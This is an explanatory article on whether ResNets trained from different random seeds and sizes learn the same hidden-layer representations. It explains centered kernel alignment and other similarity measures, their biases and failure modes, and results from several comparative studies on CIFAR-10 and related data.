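# Do ResNets trained from different seeds and sizes learn the same representations?

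## What is compared, and what "the same representation" can mean

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network that classifies images. An image passes through a long series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers it receives, and the last layer gives each possible class (cat, ship, truck) a score. Training adjusts the weights, the numerical settings inside the layers, until the scores fit a collection of labelled images. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same recipe end with different weights, though usually with almost the same accuracy. Two networks with equal accuracy may or may not compute the same things in their hidden layers, which are the layers between the image and the scores.

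### Blocks, stages and sizes

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed ResNets to cure an odd failure: adding layers to an ordinary network made it worse, even on its own training images. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, their plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, against 27.9% for the plain 18-layer one. The deeper network should never do worse in training, since its extra layers could simply copy their input, but training failed to find that solution. He and colleagues therefore made copying the default. A residual block takes an input x, runs it through two or three layers to get f(x), and adds the two:

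output = x + f(x)

If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push f(x) towards zero. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, well below the 18-layer version's. Each block adds to its input instead of replacing it, and He and colleagues found that a single layer tends to change the signal less in deeper ResNets. Any comparison of layers therefore has to allow for some resemblance between neighbouring layers of the same network that comes from the architecture itself.

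The layers are mostly convolutions. A convolution slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. A stage is a run of blocks with the same grid size. CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. For it, He and colleagues used three stages, the first with 16 channels on a 32×32 grid, the second with 32 on a 16×16 grid and the third with 64 on an 8×8 grid. Depth is the number of layers that have weights. A network with n two-layer blocks in each of the three stages, a first convolution and a final classification layer has depth 6n + 2, so six blocks per stage make a ResNet-38.

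ResNets also vary in width. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) multiplied the channels of all three stages by a factor k, the width multiplier, and kept only the first convolution at its original size. In the notation of *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020), ResNet-38 (10×) has 38 layers and stages of 160, 320 and 640 channels. The number of weights grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width. For example, a 40-layer network has 0.6 million weights at 1× and 35.7 million at 8×. Networks of quite different shapes can perform alike. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the long, thin ResNet-110 (1×) classified 94.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the short ResNet-14 (2×) classified 94.1% correctly.

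Model names can mislead about width and depth. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, ran most of their CIFAR-10 experiments on ResNet-18, a four-stage layout from the ImageNet family that starts at 64 channels. At 1× width, it starts as wide as a three-stage CIFAR ResNet at 4×. The 38 in ResNet-38 excludes intermediate results such as the output of each addition. Nguyen and colleagues compare all of these, so their charts show many more "layers" than the name suggests.

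### What a seed changes

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) defines a training configuration as everything training needs except the random seed, which includes the architecture, the dataset, and the optimization algorithm and its settings. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random flips and crops that most recipes apply to them.

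Seeds are close to interchangeable when judged by accuracy. Jordan trained 60,000 ResNets on CIFAR-10, varying only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, but most of that gap came from the particular test images used. When Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

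It also seems to matter little which source of randomness varies. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained groups of 100 ResNet-14s on CIFAR-10, varying one source at a time. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images, whether they differed in initial weights, data order, image alterations, or only the tiny rounding differences of the graphics-card software, which no seed controls. Changing a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows produced roughly as much variability as everything else. In one such pair, the accuracies were 41.3% and 30.9% after three passes through the data, and 90.1% and 90.0% at the end. So it should make little difference that some studies of representations vary only the initial weights while others also vary the data order.

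In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the instability further. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy once, and trained both copies on with identical randomness. Early in training, changing one weight was enough to make the copies reach separate solutions, meaning that the training loss (the error that training minimizes) rises along the straight line between their final weights. The effect shrank quickly as the change was made later. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, though no setting removed the early instability. Summers and Dinneen found that the effect shrank more slowly. Their ResNet-14s that shared the first 50 of 500 passes through the training data still varied in accuracy nearly as much as the others. But these networks trained with different randomness from that point to the end, a much larger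 disturbance than a single small change to the weights.

All this concerns weights and outputs. Two networks can have similar representations even if their weights lie in different regions of weight space, as Kwok and colleagues point out.

### A layer as a matrix

To compare hidden layers, researchers feed the same images to both networks and record each layer's output. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the methods by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines the representation at a layer as a matrix in which each row holds the layer's activations for one input and each column holds one neuron's activations across all inputs.

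In a convolutional layer, every position of every channel counts as a neuron, so flattening the grids into one row per input gives very large matrices. The matrix for the first stage of ResNet-38 (1×) has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 columns, and the one for ResNet-38 (10×) has 163,840. One can't be subtracted from the other because their shapes differ.

Even when the shapes match, subtraction is the wrong comparison. For example, network A might have a layer of three neurons that feeds a single output, and network B might be a copy of A with neurons 1 and 2 swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights.

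| | Network A (neurons 1, 2, 3) | Network B (neurons 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for image 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Activations for image 2 | 0, 3, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Outgoing weights | 1, −1, 2 | −1, 1, 2 |
| Output for image 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Output for image 2 | −1 | −1 |

The two networks compute the same function for every possible image, but their matrices differ. The first neuron in A responds to exactly the image that leaves the first neuron in B inactive. One network also can't use the other's activations directly, because multiplying A's activations by B's outgoing weights gives 0 and 5 instead of 4 and −1. Bansal and colleagues make the same point about plugging one network's layers straight into another. The order of the neurons is arbitrary and results from the random initialization. The 16 channels between the two convolutions of one thin block can be arranged in about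 21 trillion orders.

### Four senses of "same"

A comparison therefore has to ignore some differences, and the result depends on which ones. The strictest sensible standard is equality **up to a permutation of neurons**. By this standard, two layers are the same if reordering the columns of one matrix yields the other, as in the table. Each neuron then has one exact counterpart in the other layer.

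Equality **up to a rotation** is looser. Each image's row gives the coordinates of a point. Rotating or reflecting all the points together can change their coordinates but not the distances or angles between images, and reordering the neurons is a special case of this. For example, if we replace the first two activations in network A, a and b, with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, image 1 moves from (2, 0, 1) to about (1.41, −1.41, 1) and image 2 from (0, 3, 1) to about (2.12, 2.12, 1). The first two neurons no longer have one-to-one counterparts, but the squared distance between the images is still 13. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue for this standard, while also allowing a uniform rescaling of all activations, and base their similarity score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), on it.

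Equality **up to any linear map** lets the cloud stretch and shear as well, so long as the change is reversible. The argument for allowing this is that the next layer can undo the change. If the activations X become XA, and the next layer's weights W become A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the output doesn't change. Kornblith and colleagues credit this argument to earlier work by Raghu and others, and reject it for two reasons. The practical reason applies when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are images, and no image's row is a linear combination of the others. Some reversible linear map then turns that layer into any other such layer, trained or untrained, so every score that ignores these maps must rate them all alike. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so even the first stage of the thinnest ResNet-38, with its 16,384 columns, is wide enough to have this problem. The more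 fundamental reason is that stretching affects training, since gradient descent fits the directions of large variation first. They also found that those directions look similar in networks from different random starts, and a standard that ignores scale misses this similarity.

Under the last standard, a layer is the same if it is **usable by the other network**. Bansal and colleagues test this by stitching, which means feeding one network's early layers into another's late layers through a small trained map and measuring the accuracy. Only the information that the later layers use affects the result. For example, adding 1,000 neurons of pure noise to a layer changes the distances between images and lowers CKA, but the map can discard the noise and the layer works as before. Usability also depends on the task. The other three standards are symmetric, but here one network may be able to use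 the other's layer without the reverse being true.

For convolutional layers, the four standards do not nest as neatly as this order suggests. Bansal and colleagues restrict the connecting map to a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels in the same way at every position and moves nothing between positions. Scrambling the pixels of every grid in one fixed way permutes the columns of the flattened matrix, so CKA does not change. But the scrambled layer would be close to useless to another network, because a 1×1 convolution cannot put the pixels back.

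### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme answers to the question of what separately trained networks have in common. In the "snowflakes" scenario, changing the random initialization, let alone the architecture, produces a network with incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representations, and better networks have better versions of them. If the second scenario is right, it should be possible to plug one good network's layers into another with little loss in performance, and layers from a stronger network should improve a weaker one.

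Good accuracy doesn't show whether two networks have learned the same representations. Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs may use dissimilar representations. An overparameterized network, one with large capacity relative to its training data, can fit that data in exponentially many ways, even if networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are counted as one. Some of these ways could amount to memorizing the images. If networks still converge, it is because of what training tends to find. The answer may also depend on the layer and on how the representations are compared. Early layers might agree where late ones do not, and two networks might differ neuron by neuron yet match closely after a rotation.

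Which sense of "the same" holds matters for interpretability, the attempt to explain what the parts of a trained network compute, because a detailed explanation often comes from studying a single trained copy. Suppose a researcher finds a channel that detects curves. If the same layer in a network trained from another seed is equal up to a permutation, that network has the same channel, and the researcher only has to find it. If the layers match only up to a rotation, the information about curves is still present but may be spread over many channels. A claim about a direction in activation space could then carry over, but a claim about one channel would not. If each training run produces a unique representation, the finding describes only one network, and the researcher would have to start again after every retraining.

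## How centered kernel alignment scores two layers, and what distorts the score

CKA compares the similarities between images in one layer with those in the other, without pairing up the neurons of the two networks. The score is high if images that have similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other.

### From activations to a score

Let X be the matrix of one layer's activations, with one row for each of n images, and let Y be the matrix of another layer's activations for the same images. Each column is a neuron, and X and Y can have different numbers of columns. In this small example, X has two and Y has one.

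| | X (neurons 1, 2) | X after centering | Y | Y after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1, 3 | −1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Image 3 | 2, 0 | 0, −2 | 1 | −2 |

Centering subtracts each column's mean. Without it, the part of the activations shared by every image would make all images look alike.

Next, we compare every pair of images within each layer by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products. This gives an n × n similarity matrix for each layer, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. In the example, K has the rows (2, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 4), and L has the rows (1, 1, −2), (1, 1, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). Both are 3 × 3, so we can compare them even though the layers have different widths. In both matrices, image 3 has a negative similarity to the other two images, but images 1 and 2 have identical activations only in Y.

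To compare the matrices, we multiply them entry by entry, add up the results and divide by (n − 1)². This is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Papers usually write the centering into the formula, as a matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ that subtracts the row and column means of K and L:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

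In the example the sum is 36, so HSIC is 9. But HSIC grows with the size of the activations, and doubling every number in X would quadruple it. CKA removes this effect by dividing by the HSIC of each layer with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels. The squared entries of K sum to 40 and those of L to 36, so CKA is 36/√(40 × 36), or about 0.95. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

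Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from comparing neurons instead of images:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how closely one neuron in Y and one in X vary together across the images. In the example, YᵀX is (0, 6) because Y is uncorrelated with neuron 1 and follows neuron 2 closely. The result is again 36/(√40 × 6), or 0.95. Which form is more efficient depends on the layer. For the first stage of ResNet-38 (10×) and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an image-by-image matrix has 100 million entries, while a neuron-by-neuron matrix has almost 27 billion.

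The version described so far is linear CKA, which measures the similarity of two images by the dot product of their activations. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, where similarity falls as the distance between their activations grows, so close neighbours count for more. The two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work uses linear CKA.

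### Rotations, scaling and stretching

Rotating a layer's activations means replacing X with XU, where UUᵀ = I. The similarity matrix K = XXᵀ becomes XUUᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so the score doesn't change. Multiplying all activations by a number a multiplies K by a², but this factor appears in both the numerator and denominator of the CKA formula and cancels.

Stretching only one direction, however, can change CKA. If we triple the activations of neuron 1 in the example, CKA falls from 0.95 to 0.32, even though the next layer could undo the change.

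As Kornblith and colleagues prove, a score that ignores such changes can't tell apart layers with at least as many neurons as images. Suppose X and Y are both n × p matrices of rank n, meaning that no image's row is a combination of the others. We can add p − n further rows to each matrix to make them square and invertible, and call the results X′ and Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible too, and XA = Y. If a score s ignores every invertible linear map, it follows that

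s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for any third layer Z. This rules out canonical correlation analysis (CCA) for very wide layers. CCA looks for pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the images line up as closely as possible, and then averages the correlations.

### Large components count most

The price of noticing stretches is that directions with large variation dominate the score. We can see how by splitting each layer into principal components. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most across images, the second is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each component i has a variance λᵢ and a pattern uᵢ, which lists how far each image lies along it. In these terms, linear CKA is

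CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ(X) λⱼ(Y) ⟨uᵢ(X), uⱼ(Y)⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ(X)² · √Σⱼ λⱼ(Y)²)

The squared product ⟨uᵢ(X), uⱼ(Y)⟩² is 1 if two components have the same pattern across images and 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

For example, suppose two layers each have two components, with variances 9 and 1. The denominator is √(81 + 1) × √(81 + 1) = 82. If only the second components coincide and all other pairs are orthogonal, the numerator is 1 × 1 = 1, and CKA is 1/82, or about 0.01. If only the first components coincide, the numerator is 9 × 9 = 81, and CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99. In both cases the layers share one of their two components, so the mean squared correlation from CCA, which does not use the variances, is 0.5.

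This weighting is useful if the small components are mostly noise. Networks trained from different random starts do share mainly the large components. In Kornblith and colleagues' small convolutional networks, the last hidden layer had 64 neurons, but the part shared between networks had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. However, small components can also carry information that later layers use, and then two layers can score high despite a real difference between them.

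Nguyen and colleagues point out that when one principal component accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA reduces to the squared alignment of the two layers' first components, regardless of what else the layers contain. This happens in very wide or deep ResNets, where a few images with very large activations can determine the first component.

### Finding the matching layer in another network

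Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for any similarity score. When two networks have the same architecture but are trained from different random starts, each layer in one should score as most similar to the layer in the same position in the other. They ran the test on ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a design they call Tiny-10, a convolutional network without shortcuts that has ten layers of 16 to 64 channels. The networks' average accuracy was 89.4%.

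| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with RBF kernel (narrow, medium, wide) | 80.6%, 99.1%, 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC (no normalization) | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation, mean squared correlation) | 9.9%, 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (mean correlation, mean squared correlation) | 1.4%, 10.6% |

SVCCA runs CCA on only the largest components, here enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the layer's activations. The test excludes the final class scores, leaving nine layers to choose from, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Most of the CCA variants do no better.

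The theorem about wide layers doesn't explain this failure, because Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 training images, far more than the roughly 16,000 neurons in the widest layer of a Tiny-10. A more likely cause is that CCA weights the many small, noisy components as heavily as the few large ones.

CKA isn't always better than CCA at matching layers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers trained to translate English into German. Linear CKA found the right one of 12 sublayers between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from. For CCA with squared correlations, the range was 87.8% to 95.3%. All the sublayers in these models have the same width, so the task may suit CCA better.

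The result from Tiny-10, which is also not a ResNet, seems to carry over to ResNets. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different initializations and compared them in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. On average, each layer had its highest CKA with the same layer of the other networks.

The test checks only whether the corresponding layer scores highest. If layer 5 of one network scores 0.6 with layer 5 of another and 0.5 with every other layer, CKA passes, though 0.6 may not be a close match. Relying on CKA here is also somewhat circular. The test is based on the assumption that layers in the same position should be the most similar, and researchers then use the measure that passed to argue that separately trained networks are similar. Still, the assumption could easily have been wrong. If each seed arranged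 its computation differently, no measure would find the corresponding layer 99% of the time.

### Too few images

Computing CKA on a whole test set at once takes a lot of memory. At four bytes per number, the activations of a single first-stage layer in ResNet-38 (10×) for 10,000 images take up about 6.6 gigabytes, and a full comparison needs every layer of both networks. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use minibatches of 256 images and go through the test set ten times, drawing each image once per pass. For each batch, they compute HSIC for X with Y, X with itself and Y with itself. They average each of the three values over all the batches and only then take the ratio. They prove that the result converges to the value for the full dataset.

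The ordinary HSIC formula inflates CKA, and small batches make this much worse. The diagonal of a similarity matrix compares each image with itself, so its entries are large in any layer. When a layer has many more neurons than there are images, two rows of random numbers are nearly at right angles, so almost all the off-diagonal entries are close to zero by comparison. All such matrices look alike, so CKA is high even if the layers are unrelated.

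Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two unrelated random matrices with n rows and p₁ and p₂ columns. If both have p columns, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

Two random matrices as wide as the first stage of ResNet-38 (1×) would score about 0.62 with 10,000 images and 0.98 with 256. At 10× width, they would score 0.94 even with 10,000 images. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than there are neurons, so this bias should be smaller for them. But the bias rises with width, so in a study of width, wide networks would look more alike than thin ones even if training had nothing to do with it.

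The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues use is an unbiased estimator of HSIC. It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃, and corrects the averages accordingly:

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The expected value no longer depends on the batch size. The debiased score can fall slightly below zero when two layers are unrelated.

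Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random matrices with between 10 and 250,000 columns. The ordinary score rose as the number of columns increased, while the debiased score stayed near zero. They then compared the layers of a ResNet-18 with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 images. When they shuffled the scans so that each row belonged to the wrong image, ordinary CKA fell only slightly, while debiased CKA dropped to zero. Shuffling the rows of one matrix is a quick check that would catch the same error in a comparison of two networks.

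Even with the bias removed, a small sample makes the score noisy. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that on ImageNet, most versions of CKA, including linear CKA, stabilized at about 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel needed 30,000 because it depends on fine details of particular images. If the ImageNet result carries over, the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images, is about large enough for linear CKA.

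### Moving some of the images

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how CKA responds to a simple change. Take a layer's activations and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the images where they are and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

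ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √D

Here m is the average position of the images that stayed in place, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activations, and D estimates how many components the layer effectively uses. In the component form, the score falls because the shift gives the copy a new component with very large variance, and no component of the original matches it.

The fraction ρ can be as small as one image. After centering, moving the activations of all the other images in one direction is the same as moving that image's activation in the opposite direction. With 10,000 images, ρ/(1 − ρ) is then about 0.0001. If the image has an activation of average size and D is 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though the two layers match on the other 9,999 images.

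The change may also have no effect on what the network does, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues showed something close to this on a nine-layer convolutional network. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, fitted a linear classifier with about 91% accuracy, and shifted one class in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries. The classifier still had over 90% accuracy on the shifted activations, but CKA quickly fell to almost 0. Moving a single image had a similar effect, but only at a much greater distance.

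Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have whatever CKA scores they chose. Researchers often display a network's structure as a heatmap of CKA between all pairs of layers. Davari and colleagues added a target heatmap to the training objective, along with a penalty for changing the network's outputs. One small network's accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they made all its layers score as similar, and 85.4% after they made them score as different as possible. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword. When they trained wider ResNet-34s to match the heatmap of a 1× width network, accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at 2× width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at 4×, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at 5×. In the small network whose layers they had made score as similar, part of one class had moved far away from all the other images, as the theorem describes, although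 the training objective didn't specify this.

These experiments prove that CKA can, in principle, fail to track function. They are weaker evidence about ordinary comparisons between seeds, because no one optimizes those networks to produce a particular score. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they study may not occur in many applications, and that they don't mean to discredit earlier work with CKA. They advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or differs between the networks. Their view seems fair for ResNets of moderate size trained with the same recipe, but it is less reassuring for very wide or deep ones, where extreme activations arise without manipulation. Stitching should be less vulnerable, because the connecting layer can discard a direction that the later layers don't use.

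Researchers have continued to use CKA since then. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) chose it to compare convolutional networks because of its robustness, which Davari and colleagues question. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) concludes more cautiously that two layers with high CKA have similar geometry but are not necessarily copies of each other.

### Similar pictures, similar activations

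CKA can also be too high. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels will produce nearly the same activations in the early layers of almost any network, trained or not. The similarities between images in two early layers can therefore match simply because both layers received the same images.

Cui and colleagues illustrated this with the first layer of ResNet-18. They made two useless, random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it that they had trained further on CIFAR-10.

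The correction first computes a similarity matrix for the raw pixels. It then uses regression to estimate how much of each layer's similarity matrix the pixel matrix can account for, subtracts that part, and computes CKA on the rest. The scores became 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. This illustration used only 20 images, so some of the original 0.99 may come from the small-sample bias.

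A larger test by Cui and colleagues supports the same point. They compared 50 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many of the 50 pairs were clearly more similar than random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, no pairs passed this test with ordinary CKA when the random networks were made by adding noise, and 28% passed when they were made by shuffling the weights. With the corrected version, every pair passed in both cases. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% passed with either version. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers do differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. Their correction also assumes that pixel similarity simply adds to whatever else a layer represents, which is less plausible in deep layers.

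Davari and colleagues found the same problem when they compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with an untrained network and with one that had memorized random labels. CKA was fairly high in the early layers in both comparisons, even though the filters looked quite different and the features weren't equally useful for classification.

This isn't obviously an error. If two layers both preserve the similarities between the pixels, their representations are alike in the sense that CKA measures. But the score is evidence that training led both networks to the same features only to the extent that it exceeds the score of untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues made this comparison on plain convolutional networks and found that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones. The high early-layer scores across seeds therefore can't be due entirely to the pixels,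 but a raw score of 0.9 in the first few layers is weaker evidence of shared learning than the same score near the end of the network.

### Testing the measures against what networks do

Different similarity measures lead to different conclusions about whether seeds matter, so researchers have looked for an independent way to judge the measures. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) borrow the ideas of sensitivity and specificity from statistics. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

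The first tests used BERT, a Transformer that processes text. The specificity test compared copies trained from different seeds. Measured by projection-weighted CCA, one copy's seventh layer was further from the other copy's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, and distinguished the other copy's seventh layer from the first copy's fourth or tenth layer.

To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted the deletions as detectable once the measured distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. To check the real damage, they trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative sentences using only the remaining activations. With the intact layer, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

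| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The CKA result follows from the component form, in which small components barely count. The result also limits what a high score between two seeds can establish. By CKA, a BERT layer is about as far from the same layer trained from another seed as it is from a copy of itself with 97% of its components removed. Two seeds could agree only on the largest few percent of their components, and their disagreement on the rest would barely lower the score. The 97% figure comes from one layer of a language model, and the percentage for a ResNet could be quite different.

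Orthogonal Procrustes, an older method, rotates one layer's points to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotations, but it gives less extra weight to high-variance components. In the example with variances 9 and 1, the overlap that Procrustes uses is 0.9 if only the first components coincide and 0.1 if only the second ones do, compared with 0.99 and 0.01 for CKA.

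Ding and colleagues then used their two ideas to build a benchmark of 30,480 comparisons, drawn from networks that include 100 ResNet-14s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each set of networks, they checked whether a larger distance between two representations went with a larger difference in performance, such as accuracy on unfamiliar data. Procrustes did consistently well, while CKA and CCA showed the weaknesses that the simpler tests had suggested. On one set of networks, no measure did significantly better than chance.

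*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark for such measures, uses two kinds of ground truth. The first is the networks' predictions, since representations should differ more when the outputs do. The second is the design of the experiment: researchers build groups of networks that should be similar within a group and different between groups, and a measure does well if it can tell the groups apart. This test only compares scores with each other, so it doesn't require deciding whether a score of 0.7 is high.

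Neither kind of ground truth can show whether two seeds learn the same representations. A measure that tracks predictions could miss differences between networks whose outputs agree. Grouping all seeds of one architecture together assumes that they are alike, as the layer-identification test does. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and stating which kind of similarity each one captures. If two layers score as close on both CKA and Procrustes, agreement on the few largest components is a less likely explanation than if they score as close on CKA alone.

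## Which layers match across seeds, widths and depths

Nguyen and colleagues used CKA to compare ResNets of many sizes, each trained from several seeds. In small networks, the layers match well across seeds. Very wide or very deep networks develop a long run of layers that are nearly identical to one another but quite different from the layers of the same network trained from another seed.

### The networks

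The 2020 study used two families of ResNets, one deep and one wide, both built on the three-stage CIFAR layout. The deep networks have 32, 44, 56, 110 or 164 layers, all at 1× width. The wide ones have 14, 20, 26 or 38 layers, each at widths of 1×, 2×, 4×, 8× and 10×. With ten seeds for each of these 25 shapes, the CIFAR-10 comparison covers 250 networks. Each network trained for 300 passes through the data, with random flips and shifts of up to four pixels. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the study on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and added networks with 218 and 224 layers there.

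Larger networks were more accurate, and adding width helped more than adding depth. Going from 32 to 164 layers at 1× width raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.5% to 94.4%, while going from 1× to 10× width at 38 layers raised it from 93.8% to 95.7%.

### How to read a similarity map

For each network, Nguyen and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of layers and drew the scores as a square map. Both axes list the layers from input to output, and each cell's colour shows the CKA between its row's layer and its column's layer. When a network is compared with itself, the map is symmetric and every score on the diagonal is 1. If the rows come from one network and the columns from another, the diagonal shows the scores for layers in the same position, which need not be high.

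Each map has rows for the activations before and after each batch normalization (which rescales every channel), after each ReLU (which sets negative activations to zero), and after each addition of a block's output to its input, so the map for ResNet-164 has at least 500 rows.

Even an ordinary ResNet produces a checkerboard, which comes from the shortcuts. We can reproduce it with the component form of CKA. Suppose the signal entering the first block, x₀, varies along one component with variance 4. The block computes f₁, which varies along one unrelated component with variance 1, and adds it to x₀ to get x₁. A second block does the same with another unrelated component, f₂, to get x₂. If the three components lie in separate directions among the neurons, the CKA scores are:

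| | x₀ | f₁ | x₁ | f₂ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.94 |
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| x₁ | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| x₂ | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1 |

The x layers score at least 0.94 with each other because each one contains everything in the x layers before it. The f layers contain only what their own block adds, so they never score above 0.24 with any other layer. The two kinds of layer alternate, so the scores alternate between high and low. The contrast is weaker in a real network, where f depends on the block's input. But someone who didn't know about the shortcuts could easily mistake the low scores for abrupt changes in what the network represents.

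The stages create a second regular pattern. Kornblith and colleagues mapped a ResNet-62 trained on CIFAR-10 twice, once using the layers after each addition and once using the layers inside the blocks. In both maps, layers within a stage resembled each other more than they resembled layers in other stages. A square of fairly high scores is therefore normal in any ResNet, and only one with much higher scores needs a separate explanation.

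### Agreement between seeds

For ResNet-38 (1×), Nguyen and colleagues found that the similarity map between two seeds closely resembles the map of one network against itself, including the checkerboard pattern. Layer 20 of one network, for example, is about as similar to layer 40 of the other as it is to layer 40 of its own network. The whole pattern of relationships between layers carries over from one seed to the next, which is more informative than a high score on the diagonal alone.

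The results are shown as heatmaps, with no average score for corresponding layers, so it is easier to see that the pattern is the same than to judge how closely the layers match. The heatmaps also use linear CKA without correcting for pixel similarity, so some of the agreement in the first few layers could come from feeding both networks the same images.

Class labels could also make networks' representations similar. Every accurate network has to separate cats from ships by its last layers. Two networks that both group the cats together, far from the ships, will have similar image-by-image matrices even if they arrange the individual cats in unrelated ways. Kornblith and colleagues checked for this with Plain-10, a ten-layer convolutional network without shortcuts. They computed CKA between seeds separately for the images of each class and averaged the ten scores. The results were similar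 to those for all images together, so the networks also had similar arrangements of the images within each class. The same is probably true of small ResNets, though this test didn't include them.

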